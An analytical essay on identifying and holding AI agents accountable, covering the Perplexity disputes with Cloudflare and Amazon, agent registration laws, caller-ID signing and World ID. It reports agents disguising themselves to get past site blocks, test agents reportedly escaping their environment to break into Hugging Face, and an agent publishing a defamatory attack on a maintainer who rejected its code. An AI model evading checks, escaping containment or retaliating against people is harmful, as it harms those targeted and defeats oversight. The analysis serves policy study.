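If Perplexity's figures are right, Cloudflare overstated the hidden traffic at least 60-fold. That would be a serious error, but Perplexity could still have got around many blocks with 45,000 requests a day. Signatures might not have settled the dispute, because anyone could have sent the unsigned requests.

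Cloudflare's account fits the model closely. The same operator declared itself where a label gained it access and hid otherwise. ChatGPT fits less well, because it faced the same block and stopped. OpenAI may have had more to lose from being caught, or it may simply have chosen to follow the rule, which the model doesn't allow for.

Cloudflare penalized Perplexity by removing it from its list of verified bots and, according to Tech.co's *Cloudflare Says Perplexity’s AI Bots Ignore No-Crawl Directives*, adding rules that block the hidden crawlers. A company that handles traffic for so many sites can impose a large penalty F without going to court. But removal also lowers A_d at every site that uses the list. An operator that loses verified status has less reason to declare itself next time, unless it can earn the status back.

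### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon over the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser has produced the first appeals court ruling on whether an AI agent's visit to a website can break US anti-hacking law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use an identifying name that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon had already said it wouldn't authorise the assistant, so a label would not have gained Perplexity any access.

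According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent shortly before Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, Amazon detected Comet's agent in its store that August, posing as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and, when Perplexity refused, put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around it. If that is accurate, being detected delayed Perplexity by only about a day.

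Kaba argues that a shop needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can monitor them and stop harmful behaviour. He cites reports that attackers could trick Comet with prompt injections and phishing pages. He also says Comet gives customers worse service, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery they are already expecting. But the letter demands both that Perplexity label its agent and that it respect whatever Amazon then decides to do about the agent.

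In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have a business interest to protect. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that targeted advertising stops working when no human looks at the page, and that Amazon's own shopping assistant, unlike Comet's, keeps the customer on the site.

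Disguising an agent as Chrome defeats checks that a shop may have good reason to run, and Amazon's customers would suffer if a hijacked agent got into their accounts. But a company can't be expected to volunteer a label that sites will first use to block its agent. Labelling would be much more attractive under Pattison and colleagues' proposal, which would normally let a site restrict an agent only to prevent a concrete harm.

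In March 2026 the district court found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later and lifted it on 4 August.

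The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that this means a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

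Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are best placed to guard against what it called "potentially destructive AI agents" and should set the terms for agents' access (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

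The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open what would happen if a company's own servers contacted the shop. Even so, the ruling gives agents that work through a user's browser some protection from hacking claims, and sites find these agents the hardest to tell from people. Operators therefore have a legal reason to prefer the design with the lower q.

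Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won on the hacking law in the same appeals court but later lost on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

But terms of service bind whoever agreed to them, and when someone uses a shopping agent, the customer may be the only one who did. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's analysis, asks where a win for Perplexity leaves its users. Amazon could suspend a customer's account or even sue, although the customer didn't decide how Comet identifies itself and may never have heard of the dispute. In the model, penalizing customers deters the operator only if customers leave as a result.

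### Amazon and Muse

On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined a request to take Amazon out of Muse. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them.

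The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law rather than hacking law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the court believed, it may also weaken the basis for the August ruling.

Amazon caught Meta's agent, Muse, operating without a label. A very popular agent makes so many requests that a large shop will probably notice a pattern, and the agent's maker advertises what it can do. Penalties can therefore work on companies like Meta. They work much less well on thousands of small operators who are too obscure to notice, so those operators need a reward for labeling their agents.

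About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests. The timing doesn't show that the block prompted the change. Signing wouldn't get Muse back into Amazon's store if Amazon still refused it, but it could help at shops that want Muse's customers.

### Rewards for declaring

A site can encourage operators to label their agents by giving labeled agents easier access. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an agent skip a CAPTCHA if it provides an ID, which the site could then use to trace and discourage abuse. Shopify's bots already sign their requests to get higher rate limits.

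Chan and colleagues also point to HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites now use. It became normal without a central authority to enforce it, because people came to understand its benefits and browser makers and search engines pushed for it. The comparison is encouraging, but a label can make an agent easier to turn away, which encryption didn't do to websites. Agent labels are more likely to spread as HTTPS did if the companies that control access consistently reward their use.

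Visa and Mastercard can offer operators a stronger reward for labelling their agents than most websites can, because a shopping agent needs a way to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay with its tokens, which stand in for the customer's card number. A merchant's fraud filter may flag an unknown agent that fills a basket in three seconds as a thief testing stolen cards, so being recognised through a scheme like Visa's can prevent a refused payment.

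These schemes raise A_d but do less to lower A_h. An agent in a customer's browser can still type the card number into the checkout page as a person would, and a payment network could refuse such payments only if it could detect them.

Law firms have noticed the same incentive. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* advises developers to build disclosure and activity logs into their agents so that platforms are more likely to accept them, and warns that platforms are suing AI companies over unauthorised access. This is advice to raise A_d and avoid F, but disclosure helps only where a platform is willing to accept agents.

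The law could offer a reward of its own. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry with three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
- Standard registration records defined facts about the agent and gives legal protections in return.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and a contract that both people and computers can read, for settling disputes.

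Werbach models agent registration on company law. People register companies partly because shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, and courts can remove that protection if the owners abuse it. He expects registration to give insurers the information they need to price an agent's risks. Insurance would then make registration more valuable, and the system could grow without a government mandate.

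A Delaware proposal would test a similar bargain. An AI agent could run a company that owns property and can be sued, with one human or organisation as its member. The plan's proponents write in Fortune (2026) that the company would have to hold enough capital, tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity, and explain how to complain. The programme would end after 30 months. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* adds that the member would lose limited liability for underfunding the company or using it for fraud.

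Legal protection is valuable to an operator who expects to be around when somebody sues, but almost worthless to a scammer who plans to vanish. Limited liability also leaves part of the loss with victims unless the bond is large enough. If an agent causes $50,000 of damage and its company has only a $10,000 bond, the victim largely pays for the protection the operator got by registering.

Another approach is to make hiding less useful. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that organisations should admit only registered agents. James Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, criticises a stricter proposal that would make businesses liable for dealing with an unregistered agent. The proposal is aimed at agents with no responsible person behind them. These agents can't be fined, but they still have to buy computing power and move money, so the rule would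 apply to the companies that sell to them.

That would lower A_h wherever the seller can tell that the customer is an agent. Where the seller can't tell, it could face liability for being fooled, even if it was honest. Sellers would then have good reason to demand proof from all customers, including people, or to refuse any who look at all unusual.

### Why people enrol

A person usually has less to lose by showing a personhood credential than an operator does by labelling an agent, because sites ask for the credential to let people in. Getting people to enrol is harder than getting them to show the credential, because they have little reason to enrol until many sites accept it, and sites have little reason to ask for a credential that few visitors hold. In North America, where World has about 1.1 million users, a shop that required a World ID would turn away nearly all its customers.

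World paid people in cryptocurrency to enrol, which gave them a reason to sign up before there was anywhere to use the credential. DiResta notes concerns about whether people, including many in poorer countries, understood the risks and got a fair deal. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying for iris scans there, because payment could interfere with free consent.

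The same payment puts more pressure on some people than on others. At the median wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues give, $30 of tokens would be worth about 14 hours' work in Russia and 42 in Indonesia. Someone who badly needs the money can still sensibly accept it, as people do in paid drug trials. The stronger objection is that people knew too little when they accepted. The token's price could rise or fall sharply, and few people at a scanner could judge what somebody might do with the system in ten years.

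Payment also attracts people who don't want the credential. Someone who enrolled only for the tokens loses nothing they value by selling the account, as people allegedly did in Singapore. A person who uses the credential every day to reach their bank or messages would be much less willing to sell it. Useful services are therefore a better incentive than cash, though they create a different pressure once people can't manage without them.

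### Issuers, platforms and the number of real people

An issuer that has spent heavily on enrolling people gets a return only if sites ask for proof of personhood. DiResta expects private issuers to push for their credentials to be used as widely as possible. The issuer gains whenever another site adds the check, even if that site has no bot problem, while the check inconveniences visitors and the site loses those who give up. An issuer's claim that a site needs proof therefore deserves the same caution as Amazon's claim that it needs to exclude agents. DiResta would keep much of the internet open to people who haven't verified anything.

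Advertisers want to reach real people, which gives social media platforms a reason to remove bots. But a reliable count could show advertisers that the audience is smaller than the platform has told them. DiResta recalls that Elon Musk tried to get out of buying Twitter by arguing that it had far more bots than it had disclosed.

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and a strict check would show that 80 million belong to distinct people. The platform would have to explain the lower figure to advertisers and investors, even though its real audience had never been larger. It would also lose real users who refuse the check. Few people in DiResta's survey would use such a credential on social media, so that loss could easily exceed the 20 million fake accounts.

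Much of the harm from fake accounts also falls on someone other than the platforms. DiResta describes how the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped plans for a new logo after an online backlash, and later discovered that part of the backlash was fake. By one analysis, bots wrote 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours. The backlash harmed the chain but brought the platforms more activity.

Dating apps such as Tinder have a better reason than other platforms to check that users are human, because their users want to meet people and will leave if they keep meeting bots. Other platforms may prefer an optional badge to mandatory verification. A badge lets verified users stand out without driving the rest away, and the platform doesn't have to find out how many unverified accounts belong to real people.

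## Which rules can be enforced, and where

A government can try to compel operators and platforms that have little reason to take part. A rule changes behaviour only if it sets a clear duty, binds somebody, comes with a way to detect breaches, and gives an authority power over the offender. Most rules on AI agents are weakest on detecting breaches and giving an authority power over offenders.

A simple calculation shows why a large fine may not help. Suppose an authority notices a breach with probability q, then finds the offender and collects the fine D with probability r. The expected cost of a breach is:

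q × r × D

The maximum fine in one of the US bills below is $53,000. If the authority notices one breach in ten and can collect from 80% of offending companies with a US office, each breach costs such a company $4,240 on average. If it notices the same share of breaches by anonymous operators abroad but can collect from only 1% of them, each breach costs them $53 on average. With these made-up probabilities, the fine for anonymous operators would have to be 80 times larger, about $4.2 million, to deter both groups equally, and few small operators could pay that.

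### California's bot law

California's 2018 bot law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a purchase or a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law binds the person using the bot and expressly places no duty on platforms. It has no penalty of its own, so the state has to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

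To bring a case, the state would have to find an undisclosed bot, identify who ran it, and prove what they intended. Nobody is required to help, which probably explains why DiResta found no reported enforcement. Widespread compliance seems an unlikely explanation, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing that they are AIs. Some undisclosed agents may fall outside the law because their operators don't intend to deceive anyone.

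### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Providers, usually the companies that developed the systems, must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Enforcing this rule doesn't require proof of an intent to deceive. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Act's transparency duties apply regardless of a system's risk classification, so a shopping assistant isn't exempt for being low-risk.

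The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed several other parts of the Act but kept this date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that Article 50 also covers emotion recognition, deepfakes and other synthetic content. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The mark shows that an image was made with AI but doesn't identify the agent that posted it.

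Article 50's disclosure duty applies when an AI interacts with a person. If Larkin's shopping agent chats with someone on the shoe shop's customer service team, that person should probably be told that it is an AI. When the agent loads the boots page from the shop's server, there is no person to inform, so Article 50 doesn't require a signature or an identifier. Even in the chat, the notice doesn't have to name Larkin or its customer. The rule therefore does more to reduce impersonation than to help anyone find out who is responsible for the agent.

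### Three American bills

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Senator Mark Warner cited the incident when he introduced the AI AGENT Act. He had released a draft on 29 June, before the incident became public. Two bills in the House of Representatives would also require or encourage agent identification.

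| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | In force since 2019 | People who use bots to deceive others over a sale or a vote | None of its own |
| Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | Mainly providers of AI systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Introduced on 21 July 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Very large platforms, and providers of agents that use the new access right | Federal Trade Commission penalties, counted per affected user, and loss of registration |
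| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee | Anyone who deploys or directs a bot | Up to $53,000 per violation |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | None in the sponsors' summary |

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let users of any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers have an agent act for them on the same terms they have themselves. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies, but the FTC or an approved certification body would have to evaluate the registration within 180 days.

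Providers would also owe their users duties that no contract could remove. An agent would have to protect its user's data, act with reasonable care, and not benefit itself at the user's expense. The FTC could deregister providers that break these duties and seek penalties, treating each affected user as a separate violation. The draft doesn't give a dollar amount. At about $53,000 per violation, the general maximum for breaking an FTC rule in 2025, a failure affecting 10,000 users could theoretically cost $530 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but even a small fraction would worry a large company.

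A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC, and give the provider time to fix the problem, and the provider could then appeal. This would help Tomas, who wrote an agent to reorder his mother's prescriptions, if the pharmacy is large enough to be covered. But the draft's definition of a provider includes people who run agents for themselves, so Tomas would have to register with a federal agency and accept the same duties as a company with a million customers.

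The bill's June draft has no explicit clause requiring providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that they would have to. The draft would require the FTC to ensure that requests made for a user are verifiable, and would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop standards for delegation credentials and for checking an agent's identity. Those standards could tie an agent closely to a person, but they could also leave a platform knowing only that somebody with access to Ines's account had approved the agent.

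The bill also leaves a way around registration. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Mark Warner's office says only registered agents would be able to access large platforms. The draft requires registration to use the special interface that platforms would have to provide, and it lets platforms refuse unregistered agents, but it doesn't require platforms to find agents that visit the ordinary website instead. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which is how Perplexity's assistant shopped at Amazon. A provider that lost its registration could therefore keep running agents disguised as users until a platform detected them.

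The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Laurel Lee, would bar anyone from using an undisclosed bot in a way likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It would also bar anyone from intentionally making a bot appear human "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service." The FTC and state attorneys general could sue, and a state could seek compensation for its residents. The bill doesn't give websites a new right to sue.

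The bill covers anyone who directs a bot as well as anyone who deploys one. A customer who sends an undisclosed agent to a shop might therefore be liable under the first prohibition, even though the agent's maker decided how it identifies itself. The phrase "commercial operation" is also broad enough that a shop could argue that an agent burdens its business by ignoring advertisements, and then use the agent's honest label to block it. The bill would raise the penalty for concealing an agent without improving how declared agents are treated. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, if combined with the access right in Warner's bill.

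The bill's standard of identification is also weak. A bot would count as undisclosed if it didn't give a "valid and accurate user-agent string", but that string is a self-declared name that any software can copy. The bill doesn't require a signature, so a website would still have trouble proving whose agent had visited.

The Stop Rogue AI Act mostly covers agents inside an organisation's own network. It would give NIST a year to write standards for finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. These standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep.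 Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

A hospital that followed the bill's standards could find an agent that an employee had installed without permission, but someone cheated online by a stranger's agent couldn't look that agent up. Gottheimer, one of the two sponsors, therefore greatly overstated the bill's reach when he said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country," as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The bill would work mainly through government purchasing, since a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to comply even without a fine.

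Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making technology companies liable when their agents attack others, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Axios reports that AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress, so none of these proposals seems likely to become law in its present form.

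### Downloaded models and operators abroad

A regulator can order a company that runs an agent on its own servers to add a notice that the agent is an AI, or to sign the agent's requests. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained numbers, so anyone can download and run it. Someone who runs an agent on such a model at home controls the software, and can delete an instruction to disclose that it is an AI or leave its requests unsigned. The model's developer usually can't see this and can't recall the copies.

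Europe's AI Act exempts much open-source software from its requirements, but the disclosure rules in Article 50 still apply. A developer who releases a finished chat agent may therefore have to build in a disclosure notice, but someone who downloads the agent can remove the notice with a small edit. Enforcing a law that also binds the user, like the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, still depends on an authority noticing the agent and finding the computer it runs on.

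An authority may know exactly which foreign operator is responsible and still be unable to enforce a rule against it. A US court can order an operator in another country to pay, but collecting the money may require that country's courts to cooperate. This is much less of a problem with large companies. Article 50 applies to foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU, and a company with European customers has revenue and often property there to lose. Rules are hardest to enforce against operators with no assets in the country and no public name.

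### What happened when phone companies had to sign calls

A government can instead place duties on the companies that carry an operator's messages. For example, the TRACED Act, a 2019 US law, led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require phone companies to authenticate caller ID using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The largest companies had to adopt it by June 2021, and smaller ones later.

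The phone company that puts a call on the network signs it and grades it A, B or C. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed that they may use the number shown. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed their right to the number. A C means it knows only where the call entered its network, which is common for calls from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to label or block the call.

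A signature doesn't show that a call is wanted. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and publishes measurements from its customers' networks, has found robocalls signed with all three grades, including A, the highest. Many calls also lose their signatures on the way because older network equipment can't carry them. In TransNexus's 2024 samples, fewer than half of calls arrived signed, so blocking every unsigned call would have stopped a large number of ordinary ones.

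The best-known failure came two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls showed a number connected to a former state Democratic Party chair. Lingo Telecom had given many of them an A, the highest caller ID rating, because it relied on its customer's assurance about the number. Although the caller ID was false, investigators could still trace the calls through the phone companies. The FCC fined the political consultant behind them $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

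Evidence on the overall effect of signatures is mixed. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, including welcome calls such as appointment reminders. The FTC reported that complaints about unwanted calls fell by more than half over roughly the same period. Better blocking, prosecutions and people giving up on complaining could all have contributed, so neither figure isolates the effect of signatures.

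The FCC's strongest power is over phone companies. Each has to register in a database and describe how it prevents illegal calls. If the FCC removes a company, the others must stop accepting its calls. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 companies. Removal threatens a careless phone company's entire business, and the FCC can do it without finding each of the company's customers.

A call to an American phone has to pass through companies that the FCC regulates, including the gateway companies that bring in foreign calls. The web has no equivalent. An agent needs only an internet connection, and the internet provider usually can't read the agent's encrypted requests well enough to grade them. Phone numbers also come from a controlled supply, while anyone can buy a new domain for a few dollars.

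The incentives also differ, because a bank wants its calls signed so that customers will answer, while a shopping agent that labels itself honestly may get blocked. If many scam calls still get through when registered phone companies are required to sign calls, voluntary signatures on the open web will probably stop even fewer bad agents. Voluntary signatures could more realistically protect well-known operators from impersonation and preserve evidence for investigations.

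### The orders against World

The issuer of a personhood credential is much easier to find than the operator of a hidden agent, especially if the issuer scans people's eyes in shopping centres. World has been the main test case for enforcing rules against issuers. The orders in the table concern how it enrolled people and handled their data.

| Place | What the authorities ordered | Main legal ground | Outcome |
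|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | A temporary stop to data collection in March 2024 | Emergency powers in EU data protection law, after complaints about poor information, scans of minors, and difficulty withdrawing consent | A court refused to suspend the order, and World later agreed to extend the pause |
| Portugal | A 90-day stop in March 2024 | Scans of minors, inadequate information, and no way to delete data | World paused scanning |
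| Hong Kong | An end to iris and face scanning in May 2024 | Unnecessary and excessive collection | World had to cease scanning there |
| South Korea | Fines of about 1.1 billion won in September 2024 | Failures in notice, consent and transfers of data abroad | World could continue if it made changes |
| Bavaria | A proper deletion procedure and erasure of some earlier data in December 2024 | Gaps in the legal basis under EU data protection law | World appealed |
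| Brazil | An end to payments for scans in January 2025 | Payment could interfere with free consent | The regulator kept the ban after World challenged it |
| Kenya | Suspension in August 2023, then deletion of biometric data by court order in May 2025 | Inadequate impact assessment and consent obtained through payment | The court gave World seven days to delete the data under supervision |
| Thailand | An end to scanning and deletion of data from about 1.2 million people in November 2025 | Breaches of data protection law linked to offering cryptocurrency for scans | World halted its service there |

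Governments easily noticed what World was doing and found someone they could order to stop. World needed scanners, local staff or partners, and people willing to visit them, all of which were hard to hide. In the earlier formula, both q and r were close to one. But someone who uses a private chat to rent out a credential that has already been issued is about as hard to catch as someone running an unlabelled agent.

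The orders also show that local regulators have limited power over a global credential. A regulator can stop new scans within its borders, but that doesn't by itself cancel the credentials people already hold. People may also be able to enrol in a neighbouring country. If a website required World ID everywhere, someone's access could depend on where they lived, or on whether they had enrolled before a local order took effect.

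Deleting biometric data can conflict with limiting each person to one credential. If World deletes a user's iris code but leaves her credential active, it can no longer recognise her, so she could enrol again and hold two credentials. World could cancel the first when it deletes the code, but it would need to know which credential was hers, and unlinkability is supposed to make that difficult. World has argued in Bavaria that splitting the codes between separate computers makes them anonymous under EU law. Whether that argument succeeds will affect any issuer that relies on biometrics to detect duplicates.

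The orders also differed in substance. South Korea allowed scanning to continue with better safeguards, Brazil objected to the payments, and Hong Kong considered the collection itself excessive. An issuer could stop paying applicants everywhere, but no improvement to its consent form would satisfy a regulator that considers collecting iris scans excessive. A worldwide system would therefore probably have to accept several kinds of credential, which would bring back the problem of people enrolling with more than one issuer.

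### Where a state has leverage

A state that can't reach an agent's operator may still be able to reach a company the operator depends on. The state's choice of company affects which harms it can prevent.

| Point of leverage | What it can do | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms | Refuse an agent, close an account, or ask for a credential | Agents that pass for people, and abuse on other sites |
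| Payment firms | Refuse a payment, freeze an account, or require a shopping agent to register | Agents that enter card details as a person would, and harms without a payment |
| Cloud hosts | Shut down an agent and preserve customer records | Agents on home computers or with hosts abroad |
| Personhood issuers | Refuse or revoke a credential | People who lend valid credentials, and anyone who doesn't need one |

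Payment firms look like the best place to enforce rules against fraud, because most fraudsters eventually need to receive money. Card networks already have rules for merchants and can enforce them across borders through contracts with banks. But payment records may not show that an agent was involved, and a threatening message or fake review may not require any payment. If lawmakers made payment firms responsible for every harmful agent, the firms might refuse unusual customers.

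Large platforms can see more of what an agent does, and they are easier to supervise because there are few of them. But a platform may use a safety rule to exclude a competitor, so a duty to block harmful agents should come with something like the reasons and appeals in Warner's draft.

Cloud hosts matter most for attacks that need a lot of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. This would have given investigators a name to start from, but it would not have affected agents that run on a laptop. A determined attacker could also have used a false identity, a compromised account or a host in another country.

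Issuers are easy to regulate, but stopping one from issuing credentials blocks honest applicants along with dishonest ones. Regulators can usefully require issuers to protect data, allow appeals and revoke any credential the issuer knows a criminal has bought. They can't make an issuer prevent every sale or loan of a credential after enrolment, particularly if the issuer can't see where people use their credentials. Regulating issuers also gives regulators no control over an AI agent that never presents a personhood credential.

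### Agent identities at a border

He and colleagues predict that agent identity systems will fragment between jurisdictions. Under their own system, for example, if Chen's trading agent defrauds a supplier in Lisbon, the supplier may be able to check the agent's signature. But two Chinese agencies hold the records needed to identify Chen, and a Portuguese court can't order them to disclose the records. It would have to ask Chinese authorities for help, and they could refuse.

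Common technical standards would let the supplier's computer read the credential, but they wouldn't solve this legal problem. Estonia's proposed register would likewise be open to Estonian authorities, and registration with the FTC would give the FTC power over a provider's access to large US platforms. A company whose agent works in all these places could face several registration systems with different rules on privacy and liability. Large companies can afford to comply with them all, but Tomas probably can't.

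Governments could agree to recognise one another's credentials, as EU countries already do with certain national electronic identities, and to answer one another's tracing requests. But an agreement that helps a cheated supplier find Chen could also help a government find a dissident who publishes anonymously through an agent. Countries will therefore have good reason to make tracing agreements only with countries whose courts they trust, which would exclude some of the places where fraudulent operators are hardest to reach.

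## Tracing a harmful act back to someone who must answer for it

He and colleagues divide accountability into four kinds: transparency about what agents do, reputation, prevention and attribution. They accept that all four are useful but argue that only attribution can give a harmed person a legal remedy. They limit this claim to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract. Under their strict definition, attribution must work whenever someone lawfully uses it, be unavailable to everyone else, and trace the act to a specific person or organisation rather than a likely match.

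Within those limits the claim is close to true by definition, because a court needs a defendant before it can order anyone to pay. But it is too narrow a guide to protecting people, because many victims mainly want the abuse to stop or the record corrected, and a lawsuit can easily cost more than the harm. One well-documented attack on a private individual shows what the other kinds of accountability can and cannot achieve without a court.

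### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a four-part blog series that began in February 2026, describes what happened after he rejected an agent's code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor code, so it required every submission to involve a human who understood the change.

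Shambaugh had found a small speed improvement and left it as a task for a beginner. He spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent coding it, because the project uses such tasks to teach newcomers. An account called crabby-rathbun then submitted a solution on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed crustacean emoji on the account's profile, a common sign of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh closed the submission.

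The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite, and presented invented details as fact. The agent had also searched the internet for personal information about him. It later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

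Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media reported that Ars Technica withdrew the article, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

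Shambaugh thought it was impossible to find out whose computer the agent was running on, since anyone can set up OpenClaw without registering. He asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they controlled the agent by sending him a code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would not reveal their name.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh reports that the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it did.

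The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. When the agent told them about comments on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported complaints about the attack, they told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six more days without explaining why.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but no instruction to harm anyone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. GitHub's records show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours in. This is good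 evidence that software was running, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point.

Shambaugh had some protection without going to court. He could refuse the code, and his own account of events reached enough readers to limit the damage. He cites Ars Technica as an example of reputation working properly. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement, and the reporter apologised. MJ Rathbun also had a name, but its operator could drop that name without consequence. Reputation can therefore work without a legal identity, but only if the holder wants to keep the name.

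### The same attack under four sets of rules

The agent submitted its code and published its blog through GitHub, so GitHub's rules could have affected the outcome. The table compares what happened with what might have happened if GitHub had required a personhood credential, an agent identifier, or an agent identifier plus a delegation credential.

| Rules | What Shambaugh could learn or do | What GitHub could learn or do | What a court could learn or do |
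|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | Tell that an agent was probably involved, refuse its code and reply in public | See an email address and login records, and close the account | Order GitHub and the AI companies to hand over their records |
| Personhood credential only | Learn that a distinct person was behind the account | Ban that credential, so that its holder can't return with it | Get no name from the credential, but perhaps find the operator's other account |
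| Agent identifier only | Show that the code and the attack came from the holder of one key | Block the key until the operator makes a new one | Get a name only if somebody checked who held the key |
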